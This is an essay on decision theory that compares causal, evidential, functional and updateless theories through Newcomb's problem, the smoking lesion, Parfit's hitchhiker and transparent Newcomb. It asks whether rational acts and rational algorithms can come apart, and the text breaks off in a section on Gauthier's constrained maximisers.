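# Choosing a decision algorithm when others can predict it: acts, policies and self-modification

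## Newcomb's problem and the choice between acts, policies and algorithms

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how good it would be) by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total. Most people in this literature accept this but disagree about which probabilities to use, and the disagreement matters most when someone else can forecast the agent's choice and act on the forecast.

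Anyone or anything in that position is a predictor. Predictors can be fallible and ordinary, such as an employer guessing whether an applicant will stay or a driver judging whether a stranger's promise is honest. A predictor can treat an agent well or badly because of how the agent makes decisions, before the agent has done anything. It is then no longer obvious whether a theory of rational choice should assess the single act or the whole procedure that produced it.

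### The problem

The standard example comes from the physicist William Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend and published it in 1969. *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (Nozick 1991) restates it. A small box contains $1,000, and a large box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the large one ("one-boxing"). A predictor in whom the agent has great confidence has already forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the large box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

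Nozick put no number on the predictor's accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set it at 99%, and Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make the small box transparent, as many later writers do, so that the agent can see the thousand it would be leaving behind. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, the payoffs are these:

| | Large box full | Large box empty |
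|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000. The argument for two-boxing is that the money is already in the large box or it isn't, and in either column of the table two-boxing pays $1,000 more. In other words, two-boxing dominates one-boxing, which means it does better whatever the state of the world.

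Nozick remarked in 1969 that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, that people split about evenly over which answer it is, and that many think the other half are just being silly. The split is still roughly even. According to the online encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of the professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose two boxes, 31.2% chose one, and the rest chose neither.

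### Two ways of computing expected utility

Dominance arguments can go badly wrong, so the case for two-boxing needs more support than the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He is wrong because studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities in the sum have to depend on the act, and there are two main proposals for how.

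Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the outcome is given that the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

Here A is the act, O runs over the outcomes, P is probability and U is utility. Since the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is strong evidence that the large box is full and two-boxing is strong evidence that it is empty. The sums come out as follows:

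- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent one-boxes, and would do so even if the predictor's accuracy were only slightly above chance instead of 99%. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis, 1981) shows that EDT recommends one-boxing exactly when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million. If the predictor has the same accuracy p for one-boxers and two-boxers, the condition is p − (1 − p) > 0.001, or p > 50.05%.

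A conditional probability is undefined if its condition has probability zero, so an EDT agent already certain that it will two-box can't compare one-boxing with two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that the agent starts out with some doubt about what it will do.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. Taking a box does not put money into another box, so the correlation between the choice and the contents has no place in the sum. There are several ways to write the theory down, and they agree about Newcomb's problem. David Lewis's is among the simplest. Divide the possibilities into what Lewis called dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. The expected utility of an act is its average utility across these hypotheses, weighted by how probable each one is, with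 no conditioning on the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A)

Here K ranges over the dependency hypotheses. The only two that matter in Newcomb's problem are that the large box is full whatever I do and that it is empty whatever I do. The probability that the box is full is q.

- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q
- Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

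Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 for every value of q, so the agent doesn't need an opinion about what is in the box. A perfect predictor doesn't change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Howard Sobel with the argument that a one-boxer who is certain to get a million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

A well-informed CDT agent knows that it will two-box and that the predictor has very likely foreseen this, so its q should be about 1%. It then calculates that two-boxing is worth $11,000 and one-boxing $10,000. EDT gives the same value for two-boxing, so the two theories disagree only about the value of one-boxing, which EDT puts 99 times higher.

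### Acts, policies and algorithms

Both calculations assess an act, which is what the agent does on one occasion given what it knows at the time. They could instead assess a policy or an algorithm.

A policy is a function that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In Newcomb's original problem, the agent sees the same thing whether or not the million is there, so the only policies are "one-box" and "two-box", and the difference between a policy and an act is easy to miss. The difference is clearer when the agent could make different observations. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes 1,000 agents with identical deterministic decision processes, each of which knows its own serial number. Any of them can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1 million, and volunteers get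 nothing. Agents who follow CDT or EDT never volunteer, so nobody gets anything. If everyone instead follows the policy "volunteer if my number is 1, otherwise don't", an agent that does not yet know its number should expect about $999,000. But agent 1 knows its number when it has to act, and by following the policy it loses $1 and gets nothing in return.

A decision algorithm is the procedure an agent uses to choose its acts. Different algorithms can produce the same policy. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If the options are labelled "one-box" and "two-box", such an agent one-boxes, as an EDT agent does, but only because "o" comes before "t". A predictor who cares only about what agents will do has no reason to treat these two differently, though one who cares about how they think might.

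### Applying the causal rule before the prediction

Two-boxing, often described as the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, is what causal decision theory recommends when an agent chooses an act after the prediction has been made. When the agent chooses a policy before the prediction, the same theory recommends one-boxing.

Suppose that a CDT agent, before the predictor has made any forecast, can bind itself to one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares, who cite a 2004 paper by Burgess on this point, hold that the agent would leap at the offer. The arithmetic is straightforward. A commitment made now is among the causes of the prediction, so the contents of the large box do depend causally on the choice. The relevant dependency hypotheses are that the predictor will read the commitment correctly (99%) and that the predictor will get it wrong (1%):

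- Commit to one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Commit to two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

This calculation gives the same figures as EDT without using evidential reasoning. A CDT agent that otherwise expected to two-box would pay up to $979,000 to commit to one-boxing. Once the predictor has either filled the box or left it empty, the same agent would pay up to $1,000 to get out of the commitment. Its utilities and decision theory are unchanged, but it can no longer affect the prediction, which is now in the past.

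In a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's algorithm to both the prediction and the act. The prediction determines the contents of the large box, and those contents and the act together determine the payoff. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats a graph of this kind, with the agent's disposition as the common cause of prediction and choice, as the obvious account of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares draw much the same graph, with a node for the agent's "predisposition".

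In the version of CDT built on such graphs, which uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods, an agent evaluates an act by setting the act node directly. It cuts the arrow leading into that node, follows the arrows leading out, and leaves everything else, including the prediction, as it was. Setting the algorithm node instead changes both the act and the prediction, so the evaluation depends heavily on which node the agent sets. The essay *Decision theory* describes an agent built to reason in this second way, by imagining changes to its own "innards" (the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions). Schwarz also cautions that "intervention" is a technical term in these models, and that it is far from obvious that a genuine choice between two acts is always a choice between interventions.

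The branch through the prediction is an example of a side-effect of an algorithm, meaning a consequence of having the algorithm that does not come from the acts it produces. Side-effects can also arise without a predictor, as when a slow algorithm uses up time whatever it chooses. In Newcomb's problem, the side-effect far outweighs the effect of the act. Compared with a two-boxing algorithm, a one-boxing algorithm raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99% through the prediction, which is worth $980,000, and forgoes $1,000 through the act. The difference is the $979,000 that the CDT agent was willing to pay in advance. An agent that judges its act by the act's causal consequences, after the prediction, counts only the $1,000 loss.

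### The smoking lesion

An act can be correlated with a good outcome without a side-effect of this kind. The smoking lesion, a case Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms (1980), has much the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem but a different causal structure.

In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion of the arteries makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion develop the cancer. An agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether it has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

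A CDT agent smokes, because refraining does not affect the lesion. An EDT agent, at least on the plain version of the theory, refrains, because smoking is evidence of the lesion, and this outweighs the benefit of smoking if it raises the probability of cancer by more than 0.001. Some defenders of EDT reply that the agent can already feel its urge to smoke, so the act provides no further evidence. This "tickle defence" can yield an EDT agent that smokes, but the same agent then two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Most people who hear the case think the agent should smoke. Nozick's 1969 essay contains a similar case, in which one genetic make-up disposes people both to a disease and to a certain career, and Nozick argued that nobody should avoid the career for that reason.

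A CDT agent would commit to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if it could do so before the prediction, but here it would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, even well before any cancer had spread. The commitment would cost it $1,000 without changing its chance of cancer, because the cancer depends on the lesion and the agent's algorithm does not affect the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, the algorithm does affect the forecast, because the predictor makes it by examining the agent.

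### Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb

In the smoking lesion problem, the agent chooses without knowing whether they have the lesion, and in the original Newcomb problem, without knowing whether the box contains the million. Choosing by policy rather than by act is harder to defend when the agent does know.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is the more realistic of the two standard cases. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and pay the driver. Nothing can force the agent to pay once it arrives, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Should the agent pay when it reaches the city?

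Once it is safe, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying. An EDT agent would not pay either, because it already knows that it is safe, and learning that it had paid $1,000 would only be bad news. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will very probably leave them there. If the driver misjudges 1% of those who would pay and 1% of those who would not, an agent whose policy is to pay has an expected loss of $10,990, compared with $990,000 for one whose policy is to keep the money.

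The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Gary Drescher (2006), strips out the desert and the debt of gratitude. Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor fills the large box if and only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full. An agent can see two things here and do two things in response to each, so there are four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they are worth:

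| On seeing the large box full | On seeing it empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | $990,010 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the small box | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | $10,010 |

The best policy requires the agent to leave $1,000 that it can see, even though it can also see that the million is there. CDT and EDT agents both take the $1,000. The EDT agent reverses its choice from the original problem because, once it can see what is in the box, its act is no longer evidence about the contents. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, with the full box in place of the safe arrival, and find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes.

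Published versions of transparent Newcomb differ in ways that can change the answer. In some, the predictor fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one whether it saw the large box full or empty. The agent in the top line of the table then loses the million, because it takes the small box when it sees that the large one is empty. In other versions, the predictor forecasts what the agent will in fact do. No such forecast can come true for the agent in the bottom line, because it takes both boxes if the predictor fills the large one and takes only the large one if the predictor leaves it empty. Basing the forecast on what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, as in the table, avoids both problems.

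### Does the best algorithm settle the rational act?

Before the prediction is made, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would prefer to be a one-boxer. Afterwards, it thinks one-boxing would waste $1,000. A causal decision theorist can accept both judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but not rational to one-box. To opponents, this seems to mean that followers of CDT should, by CDT's own standards, stop following it.

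Some of the disagreement may be about what decision theory is for. The online essay *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* quotes a critic who says decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not about which dispositions are desirable to have or how to program an AI. The reply is that this is "tendentious" because it wins the argument by definition. That complaint is fair as far as it goes, but we can draw the critic's distinction without assuming which side is right. We can ask which algorithm is best to have when others can predict what it will do, and then ask whether the answer settles which act is rational once the prediction has been made and the boxes are on the table.

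## The view that acts and algorithms should be judged separately

A causal decision theorist may answer that a one-boxing algorithm is the best one to have, but that taking both boxes is still the rational act. They must then explain the embarrassing fact that people who do the supposedly rational thing end up poor.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

If 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor who is right 99% of the time, about 990 of the one-boxers get $1,000,000 and the other ten get nothing. About 990 of the two-boxers get $1,000 and the other ten get $1,001,000. The one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. The one-boxers therefore ask the two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", a question from which Lewis took the title of his paper.

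Causalists accept the figures. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if a good predictor of behaviour pays generously for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well, but this doesn't make them rational. Lewis similarly argued that the two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had reserved the millions for other people before anyone chose. A two-boxer whose large box was empty would have got nothing by taking only that box.

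The reply depends on a distinction that Wells draws in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) between doing well because of your opportunities and doing well because of your decisions. Suppose a host puts a million dollars in the large box for every guest born in an even-numbered year, and most of those guests happen to take one box while most of the others take both. The one-boxers will be much richer on average, but nobody would conclude that they chose better, since they had better boxes. To judge the choices, we should compare guests who had the same boxes, and among those the two-boxers always finish $1,000 ahead. The same holds in Newcomb's problem. The ten lucky two-boxers each beat the 990 successful one-boxers by $1,000, and the other 990 two-boxers each beat the ten unlucky one-boxers by $1,000. Wells then poses a new problem in which, he argues, the same challenge is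 sound and counts against EDT.

One-boxers can point out that nobody controls their year of birth, whereas in Newcomb's problem an agent gets a full or an empty box because of how it makes decisions. That is true, and a causalist can agree. It is a reason to want a different algorithm, but the two sides disagree about whether it is also a reason to turn down the $1,000 after the prediction has been made.

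Adam Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020) makes the causalist's position look harder to defend. In the play, people who put a finger in a device that looks like an electrical outlet usually get a shock, and people who refrain usually don't. A character called Causey puts a finger in. In a footnote, Elga lists possible causalist replies. One is that readers fail to distinguish the device from an ordinary outlet. Opponents might answer that the reason not to touch an ordinary outlet is the very pattern the two share. Another reply is that turning yourself into a different sort of person can be beneficial, which a causalist can accept.

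### A pill before the prediction

Suppose the predictor will examine a CDT agent tomorrow. Today, the agent can pay $100 for a pill that will make it a one-boxer.

- Take the pill: 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $100 = $989,900
- Refuse it: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The agent should buy the pill, and CDT itself recommends doing so, just as it recommends making a binding commitment before the prediction. Yudkowsky argues more generally in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) that a causal decision-maker able to modify itself would do so for many problems of this kind.

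The next day the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, and the agent, knowing about the pill, thinks it 99% likely that the box is full. Under CDT, one-boxing is now worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000. The pill makes the agent one-box anyway, which by CDT's standard is a $1,000 mistake. The agent was still right to buy the pill, because its effect on the prediction was worth $980,000 and the total cost was $1,100, including the $1,000 left behind. The two verdicts are consistent because they concern choices made on different days, with different effects.

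The pill must either make it impossible for the agent to take both boxes or change the agent's mind about what it ought to do. If it only produced an urge to one-box and left the agent's judgement alone, the agent would pay up to $1,000 for an antidote once the boxes were in place, and a competent predictor would have foreseen that. If the pill changes the agent's mind, the causalist has to say that it produces a false but very profitable view about rationality. False views can be profitable. For example, an employer who hires only believers in astrology makes it worth believing in astrology, even though astrology is false.

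An opponent can object that beliefs should be judged by whether they fit the facts, but acts only by how well they serve the agent's ends, and that the "false" view easily does better by this second test. The causalist will say that holding the view served the agent's ends, while the act itself cost the agent $1,000.

All this assumes that the agent still has something to decide after the prediction. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) builds this assumption into the problem. Participants get ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might causally affect the prediction, and EDT and CDT would then no longer give conflicting advice. Participants must also be free to change their minds. Wolfgang Spohn holds that the decision is already made before the prediction, because later thought only reveals a view the agent already had. Neal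 answers that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. If Spohn were right, it would be hard to separate the question about the act from the question about the algorithm. Neal also argues that we could stage Newcomb problems with a moderately accurate predictor who uses ordinary statistical patterns, and that people should clearly take both boxes in those cases.

### Standards and methods

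Moral philosophers have long distinguished a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right, from a decision procedure, the method a person should use to decide. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, applies the distinction to Newcomb's problem and illustrates it with chess. The standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who relied only on that standard would play badly. It is better to follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, act utilitarians believe the right act is the one that maximises total wellbeing, but they may do more good by almost never lying and by being kind to their friends than by adding up totals. They might even do more good if they had never heard of the theory, since other people may come to see a calculating utilitarian as someone who uses them.

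The unpopular utilitarian is a closer comparison to Newcomb's problem than the chess player. Chess players need rules of thumb because they can't calculate every line, and they could do without them if they had unlimited computing power. A CDT agent with the same power would still do worse than a one-boxer when a predictor is involved. The utilitarian does badly because people react to the way she thinks, and their reaction is a side-effect of her algorithm in the same sense as a prediction. The distinction between acts and algorithms therefore applies to Newcomb's problem, but not for the usual reason, which is that the correct standard is too hard to apply directly.

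MacAskill criticizes functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone computes or models that algorithm, and so it one-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares support the theory largely by arguing that its followers get more utility. MacAskill objects that they switch between several versions of this claim, which concern how well FDT agents do in general, on average over many repetitions of one dilemma, or in possible worlds other than their own. He thinks they are mostly asking which theory would give an agent the most utility over a lifetime if the agent followed it. That is a question about decision procedures, whereas CDT and EDT are proposals about what makes an act right, so MacAskill finds it odd to treat the three as rivals.

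MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that everyone would think it great news that their beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answers that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope that she followed a different theory. He also thinks the best procedure for a human being would be a collection of quick rules of thumb rather than any of the three theories, because no brain could do the required calculations at every moment.

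One of his other examples is less convincing. He says that if his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she adopts EDT, presumably because she would then avoid behaviour correlated with the gene, such as smoking. But her avoiding it would only be evidence that she lacks the gene. If he could pick a theory for her, picking EDT would not change whether she has the gene, and it would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking. A causalist who assesses procedures should judge them by the effects of adopting them.

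### Global expected utility theory

MacAskill himself proposes applying one standard to everything. Philosophers call whatever a theory assesses an "evaluative focal point", which could be an act, a character, a motive or a set of rules. Some theories assess one of these by way of another. In Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, the best rules are those with the best consequences, and an act is right if it conforms to them, even when some other act would have done more good. Global expected utility theory assesses each focal point directly. For any x that we can assess, the right x is the one that maximises expected utility.

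If we measure expected utility causally, we get what MacAskill calls Global CDT. In the notation used earlier for CDT, it amounts to

EU(x) = Σ P(K) × U(K & x)

where K still ranges over accounts of what does and doesn't depend causally on the choice, and x can now be a character or an algorithm as well as an act. MacAskill's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to Global CDT, defecting is the right act (MacAskill assumes that the other player would use the money poorly), and the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. This can be so because the same players may meet again, because people who cooperated in the past get more opportunities to do so, or because others can tell what sort of person someone is.

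People sometimes call this "rational irrationality", but MacAskill rejects the label because the irrational act and the rational disposition that leads to it are two different things.

Whether a one-boxing algorithm is best depends on when the choice of algorithm is made. After the prediction, and with no other predictors in prospect, a one-boxer who could switch to a two-boxing algorithm would gain $1,000 by doing so, so global CDT would recommend the switch. From then on, two-boxing is both the best algorithm to adopt and the best act. One-boxing is still the best algorithm to have had all along. The verdicts on the act and the algorithm therefore differ at least as much because they apply to different times as because an act differs from an algorithm.

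### Easwaran's classification

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran reaches a similar position by classifying decision theories according to where in the causal structure they place a hypothetical intervention. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing yields $1,000 more if we intervene on the act, but one-boxing yields $979,000 more if we intervene on the algorithm. A theory can also treat more than one point of intervention as relevant, which implies that there are several notions of rationality that can conflict.

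In a comment on a July 2026 essay by Schmied, Easwaran classifies the main theories by what they evaluate and how. EDT and CDT evaluate acts, whereas FDT evaluates algorithms, or what the statistician Leonard Savage thought of as one "grand" decision about what to do in every contingency. CDT and FDT use the results of carrying out the act or algorithm, whereas EDT uses what the act correlates with. The fourth combination evaluates algorithms by what they correlate with. Schmied calls it updateless EDT and prefers it to the others.

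| | Assessed by what it would bring about | Assessed by what it correlates with |
|---|---|---|
| An act | CDT | EDT |
| An algorithm or policy | FDT, as Easwaran reads it | Updateless EDT |

Easwaran thinks that CDT and FDT are both right and answer different questions. He thinks Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm doesn't output the rational act, contrary to what we naively expect. He says he has hinted at this view in his academic work, including *Tickles, iteration, and habits* (Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear 2026).

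He compares the conflict with the one between act and rule utilitarianism. An act utilitarian asks which act would do the most good, and a rule utilitarian asks which rules would do the most good if people followed them. The comparison helps only up to a point, because most rule utilitarians think they are answering the same question as act utilitarians. They think an act is right because it follows the best rules, so they disagree with act utilitarians about which acts are right. The two views are compatible only if rule utilitarians stop judging acts.

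Schmied objects to Easwaran on similar grounds. Defenders of FDT claim that the locally irrational act is the correct act, and Schmied thinks they are right but haven't explained why. Yudkowsky, replying in the same thread, objects to the classification. He says an FDT agent treats its algorithm as fixed and its output as what it is determining, rather than treating the algorithm as something an intervention could vary. In the online essay *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, the FDT agent likewise supposes that its decision function gives a different output. If this describes FDT correctly, FDT can't be just CDT applied to the choice of an algorithm.

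Another commenter takes the opposite view, that FDT has always been what classical decision theory recommends to someone who first commits to an algorithm and then follows it. This commenter thinks the only philosophically interesting claim was that decision theory somehow requires us to think in that way, and that the rest is fairly trivial. The two sides disagree about that claim. Almost everyone accepts that one-boxing algorithms do well with predictors, and if that is all FDT amounts to, it is consistent with CDT.

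### Demski's test

The researcher Abram Demski thinks it is a mistake to reconcile the competing decision theories by giving each its own question. In *Coherent Care*, Demski (2026) defends much of updateless decision theory (UDT), on which an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior, meaning the probabilities it assigned before it observed anything in the problem at hand. He distinguishes three ways of thinking about decision theory: as the study of good advice, as the design of procedures that choose well, and as an attempt to understand the agents we find in nature. He says they correspond very roughly to Cole Wyeth's action theory, policy theory and agent theory. Wyeth treats all three as prescriptive and thinks they should be separate fields, while Demski regards them as three perspectives on a single activity. Demski counts Wyeth among those who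 would reconcile the theories in the way he rejects.

Demski's argument starts from his definition of a decision problem. Philosophers usually describe a decision problem by giving the agent's beliefs, utilities and available acts at a moment. Demski calls this a decision-point. A decision procedure is a function from decision-points to acts, and a decision problem is a function from decision procedures to outcomes, possibly with some chance involved. The problem calls the procedure at one or more decision-points and returns a record of what happened and how much utility the agent got. The procedure can affect this outcome only through the acts it returns, not through its source code.

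He had suggested something like this in a 2019 comment on MacAskill's essay, where he wrote that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of putting agents into it.

This definition lets us check whether the beliefs in a problem are true of the agent who is supposed to hold them. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the probabilities given to the procedure match what happens when that procedure is run in the problem. In his main version, "observation calibration", the probabilities an agent assigns after an observation must match those the problem generates given that observation. The condition doesn't apply to observations with zero probability.

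#### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion fails the test. Take a made-up population of 1,000 people, half of whom have the lesion, and then suppose that all of them follow CDT:

| | Smokers with the lesion | Smokers without it | Share of smokers who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary population | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| Everyone follows CDT | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 50% |

Smoking is strong evidence of the lesion in the ordinary population, but it is no evidence among CDT agents, because they all smoke. A CDT agent who knows how it decides either can't believe the statistics or can't believe that they apply to it. Demski concludes that we can't consistently put a CDT agent in this problem, and that we shouldn't judge a theory by how its agents perform when we have given them false beliefs.

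Losing this case would matter little for CDT. Smoking is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability of having the lesion, so even a CDT agent with badly calibrated beliefs smokes. The loss would matter more for EDT. Demski considers repairing EDT with a "trembling hand", which makes the agent take every act at least occasionally by accident. If the accidents are unrelated to the lesion, smoking is no evidence of it, and a calibrated EDT agent will smoke. This removes the standard example of EDT going wrong, which is also one of the cases in which Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT.

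Lewis had already resisted a requirement of this kind. In a passage that Demski quotes, he accepts that the tickle defence proves a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem. But he thinks decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and don't know themselves well. Demski replies that nobody designing an agent puts flaws into it on purpose. That is a fair reply if we are building an agent, but less so if we are advising an existing smoker. Demski also grants that agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances and that learning doesn't always correct this.

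Not everyone agrees with Lewis about how much self-knowledge achieves, either. Some philosophers have used models of deliberation, in which an agent revises its inclinations step by step, to argue that the tickle defence fails. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Huttegger argues that the defence works when deliberation is modelled properly, though he calls his proposal modest. Khan takes up Huttegger's framework in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) and notes that critics think earlier attempts to reconcile the two theories failed.

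The phrase "put in" is also ambiguous. Suppose that the lesion tends to make people adopt CDT. If we select people who already follow CDT, many of them will have the lesion, and CDT will seem to do badly for a reason unrelated to its advice. If we instead install CDT in people at random, the lesion will be no more common among them than among anyone else. Demski's definition needs the second reading if it is to credit procedures only for what they bring about, and that reading brings a causal idea into the definition of a decision problem.

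#### Transparent Newcomb

Transparent Newcomb passes Demski's test. The problem first asks the procedure what it would do on seeing the large box full. The predictor then fills the box or leaves it empty, and gets this right 99% of the time. Finally the problem shows the agent the actual boxes and asks for a choice. Any procedure can go through these steps, and the averages are the ones given earlier: $990,010 for the best policy and $11,000 for one that always takes whatever money is there. (Demski's own discussion switches to an empty large box partway through, but on seeing that the best policy is simply to take the thousand.)

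Demski concludes that if we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average performance, then one-boxing is better here regardless of which question we are asking.

A defender of separate verdicts can accept the first condition and reject the second. With a 99% predictor, one two-boxer in a hundred sees a full large box. That agent correctly believes that there is $1,000,000 in the large box and $1,000 in the small one, and taking both gets it $1,001,000. The case is legitimate by the standard of calibration, but it doesn't follow that the agent should leave $1,000 behind. That conclusion comes from averaging over all the agents who run the procedure, including the 99 who see an empty box. This average assesses the procedure, and Global CDT already gives the same verdict on which procedure did best. Demski has a good argument that a description of a single decision-point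 leaves out something we need in order to compare procedures, but it doesn't show that acts have no standard of their own.

He acknowledges that UDT needs a prior, which his decision problems don't supply, so the prior has to come with the procedure. CDT and EDT need only what is in the decision-point (plus causal information, for CDT). He also offers a second definition of calibration, under which an agent that seems to see a full box must allow for the possibility that it exists only in the predictor's imagination. He thinks this version favours theories on which agents update on what they see, and he is not sure that it is any less general than the first.

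#### Decisions that work against each other

Demski's last argument doesn't depend on calibration. The parts of agents found in nature mostly work together. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An agent's decisions should share a common purpose in the same way, so good advice shouldn't set some of them against others.

By this standard, the pill seems to count against CDT. The agent pays $100 on Monday to become a one-boxer, and on Tuesday, if the pill hasn't changed its judgement, it would pay up to $1,000 to stop being one. A causalist has to approve of both payments, though the agent's utilities and theory are the same on both days.

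The causalist can reply that the agent could influence the prediction on Monday but can't on Tuesday, and that it is reasonable to pay for something while it is useful and pay to be rid of it afterwards. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the agent could foresee on Monday exactly what it would want on Tuesday. People do bind their future selves, but usually because they expect to be weak or confused, whereas this agent expects to be thinking perfectly clearly.

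A better answer comes from Demski's own attempts to make the principle precise. One version treats a procedure as conflicted if some alternative would be better for at least one of its decision-points and worse for none. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that sees a full large box does worse, by its own judgment, if it leaves the small box, so switching to one-boxing doesn't obviously count as an improvement for every decision-point. Another version, which he says he hasn't completely worked out, lets an agent care only about utility in the world that turns out to be real. Such an agent may update on everything it sees without conflicting with itself. So the principle, as it stands, doesn't rule out what CDT recommends on Tuesday.

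A remaining objection is that no agent can follow both halves of the advice, because an agent with a one-boxing algorithm won't take both boxes. Defenders can reply that the same thing happens in ethics. A parent who loves a child as a good parent should will sometimes favour that child when helping strangers would do more good, and we can think well of the love and still regret the act. Defenders can add that the agent never receives conflicting instructions at the same time. Before the prediction it should become a one-boxer if it can, and afterwards it should take both boxes if it still can. But if the agent has no pill to take and no other way to bind itself, following these instructions perfectly leaves it with an expected $11,000.

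## The view that a good disposition or commitment settles later acts

Some philosophers judge the algorithm and the act together. They hold that if it is rational to become an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind, it is also rational to leave it behind when the time comes, even if no pill or contract forces the agent to. An agent who reasons this way does not need a pill, because it can become a one-boxer by seeing that it has good reason to be one. It can then one-box without thinking this a mistake.

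### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier gave the best-known version of the view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he argued that keeping agreements is rational even when breaking them would pay. On the usual theory of self-interest, an act is rational if it has the highest expected benefit for the agent. As Parfit (2001) explains in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Gauthier applied this test to dispositions rather than directly to acts. A disposition is rational if having it has the highest expected benefit for the agent, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. Gauthier called people who apply the test to each act "straightforward maximisers" and people who keep fair agreements with others like themselves "constrained maximisers".

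The argument needs other people to be able to tell, at least roughly, who is trustworthy. Suppose you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs to you:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

The other player will cooperate only if they read you as a cooperator, and they read you correctly with probability r. The two dispositions are then worth:

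- Cooperating: r × 2 + (1 − r) × 0 = 2r
- Defecting: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3 = 3 − 2r

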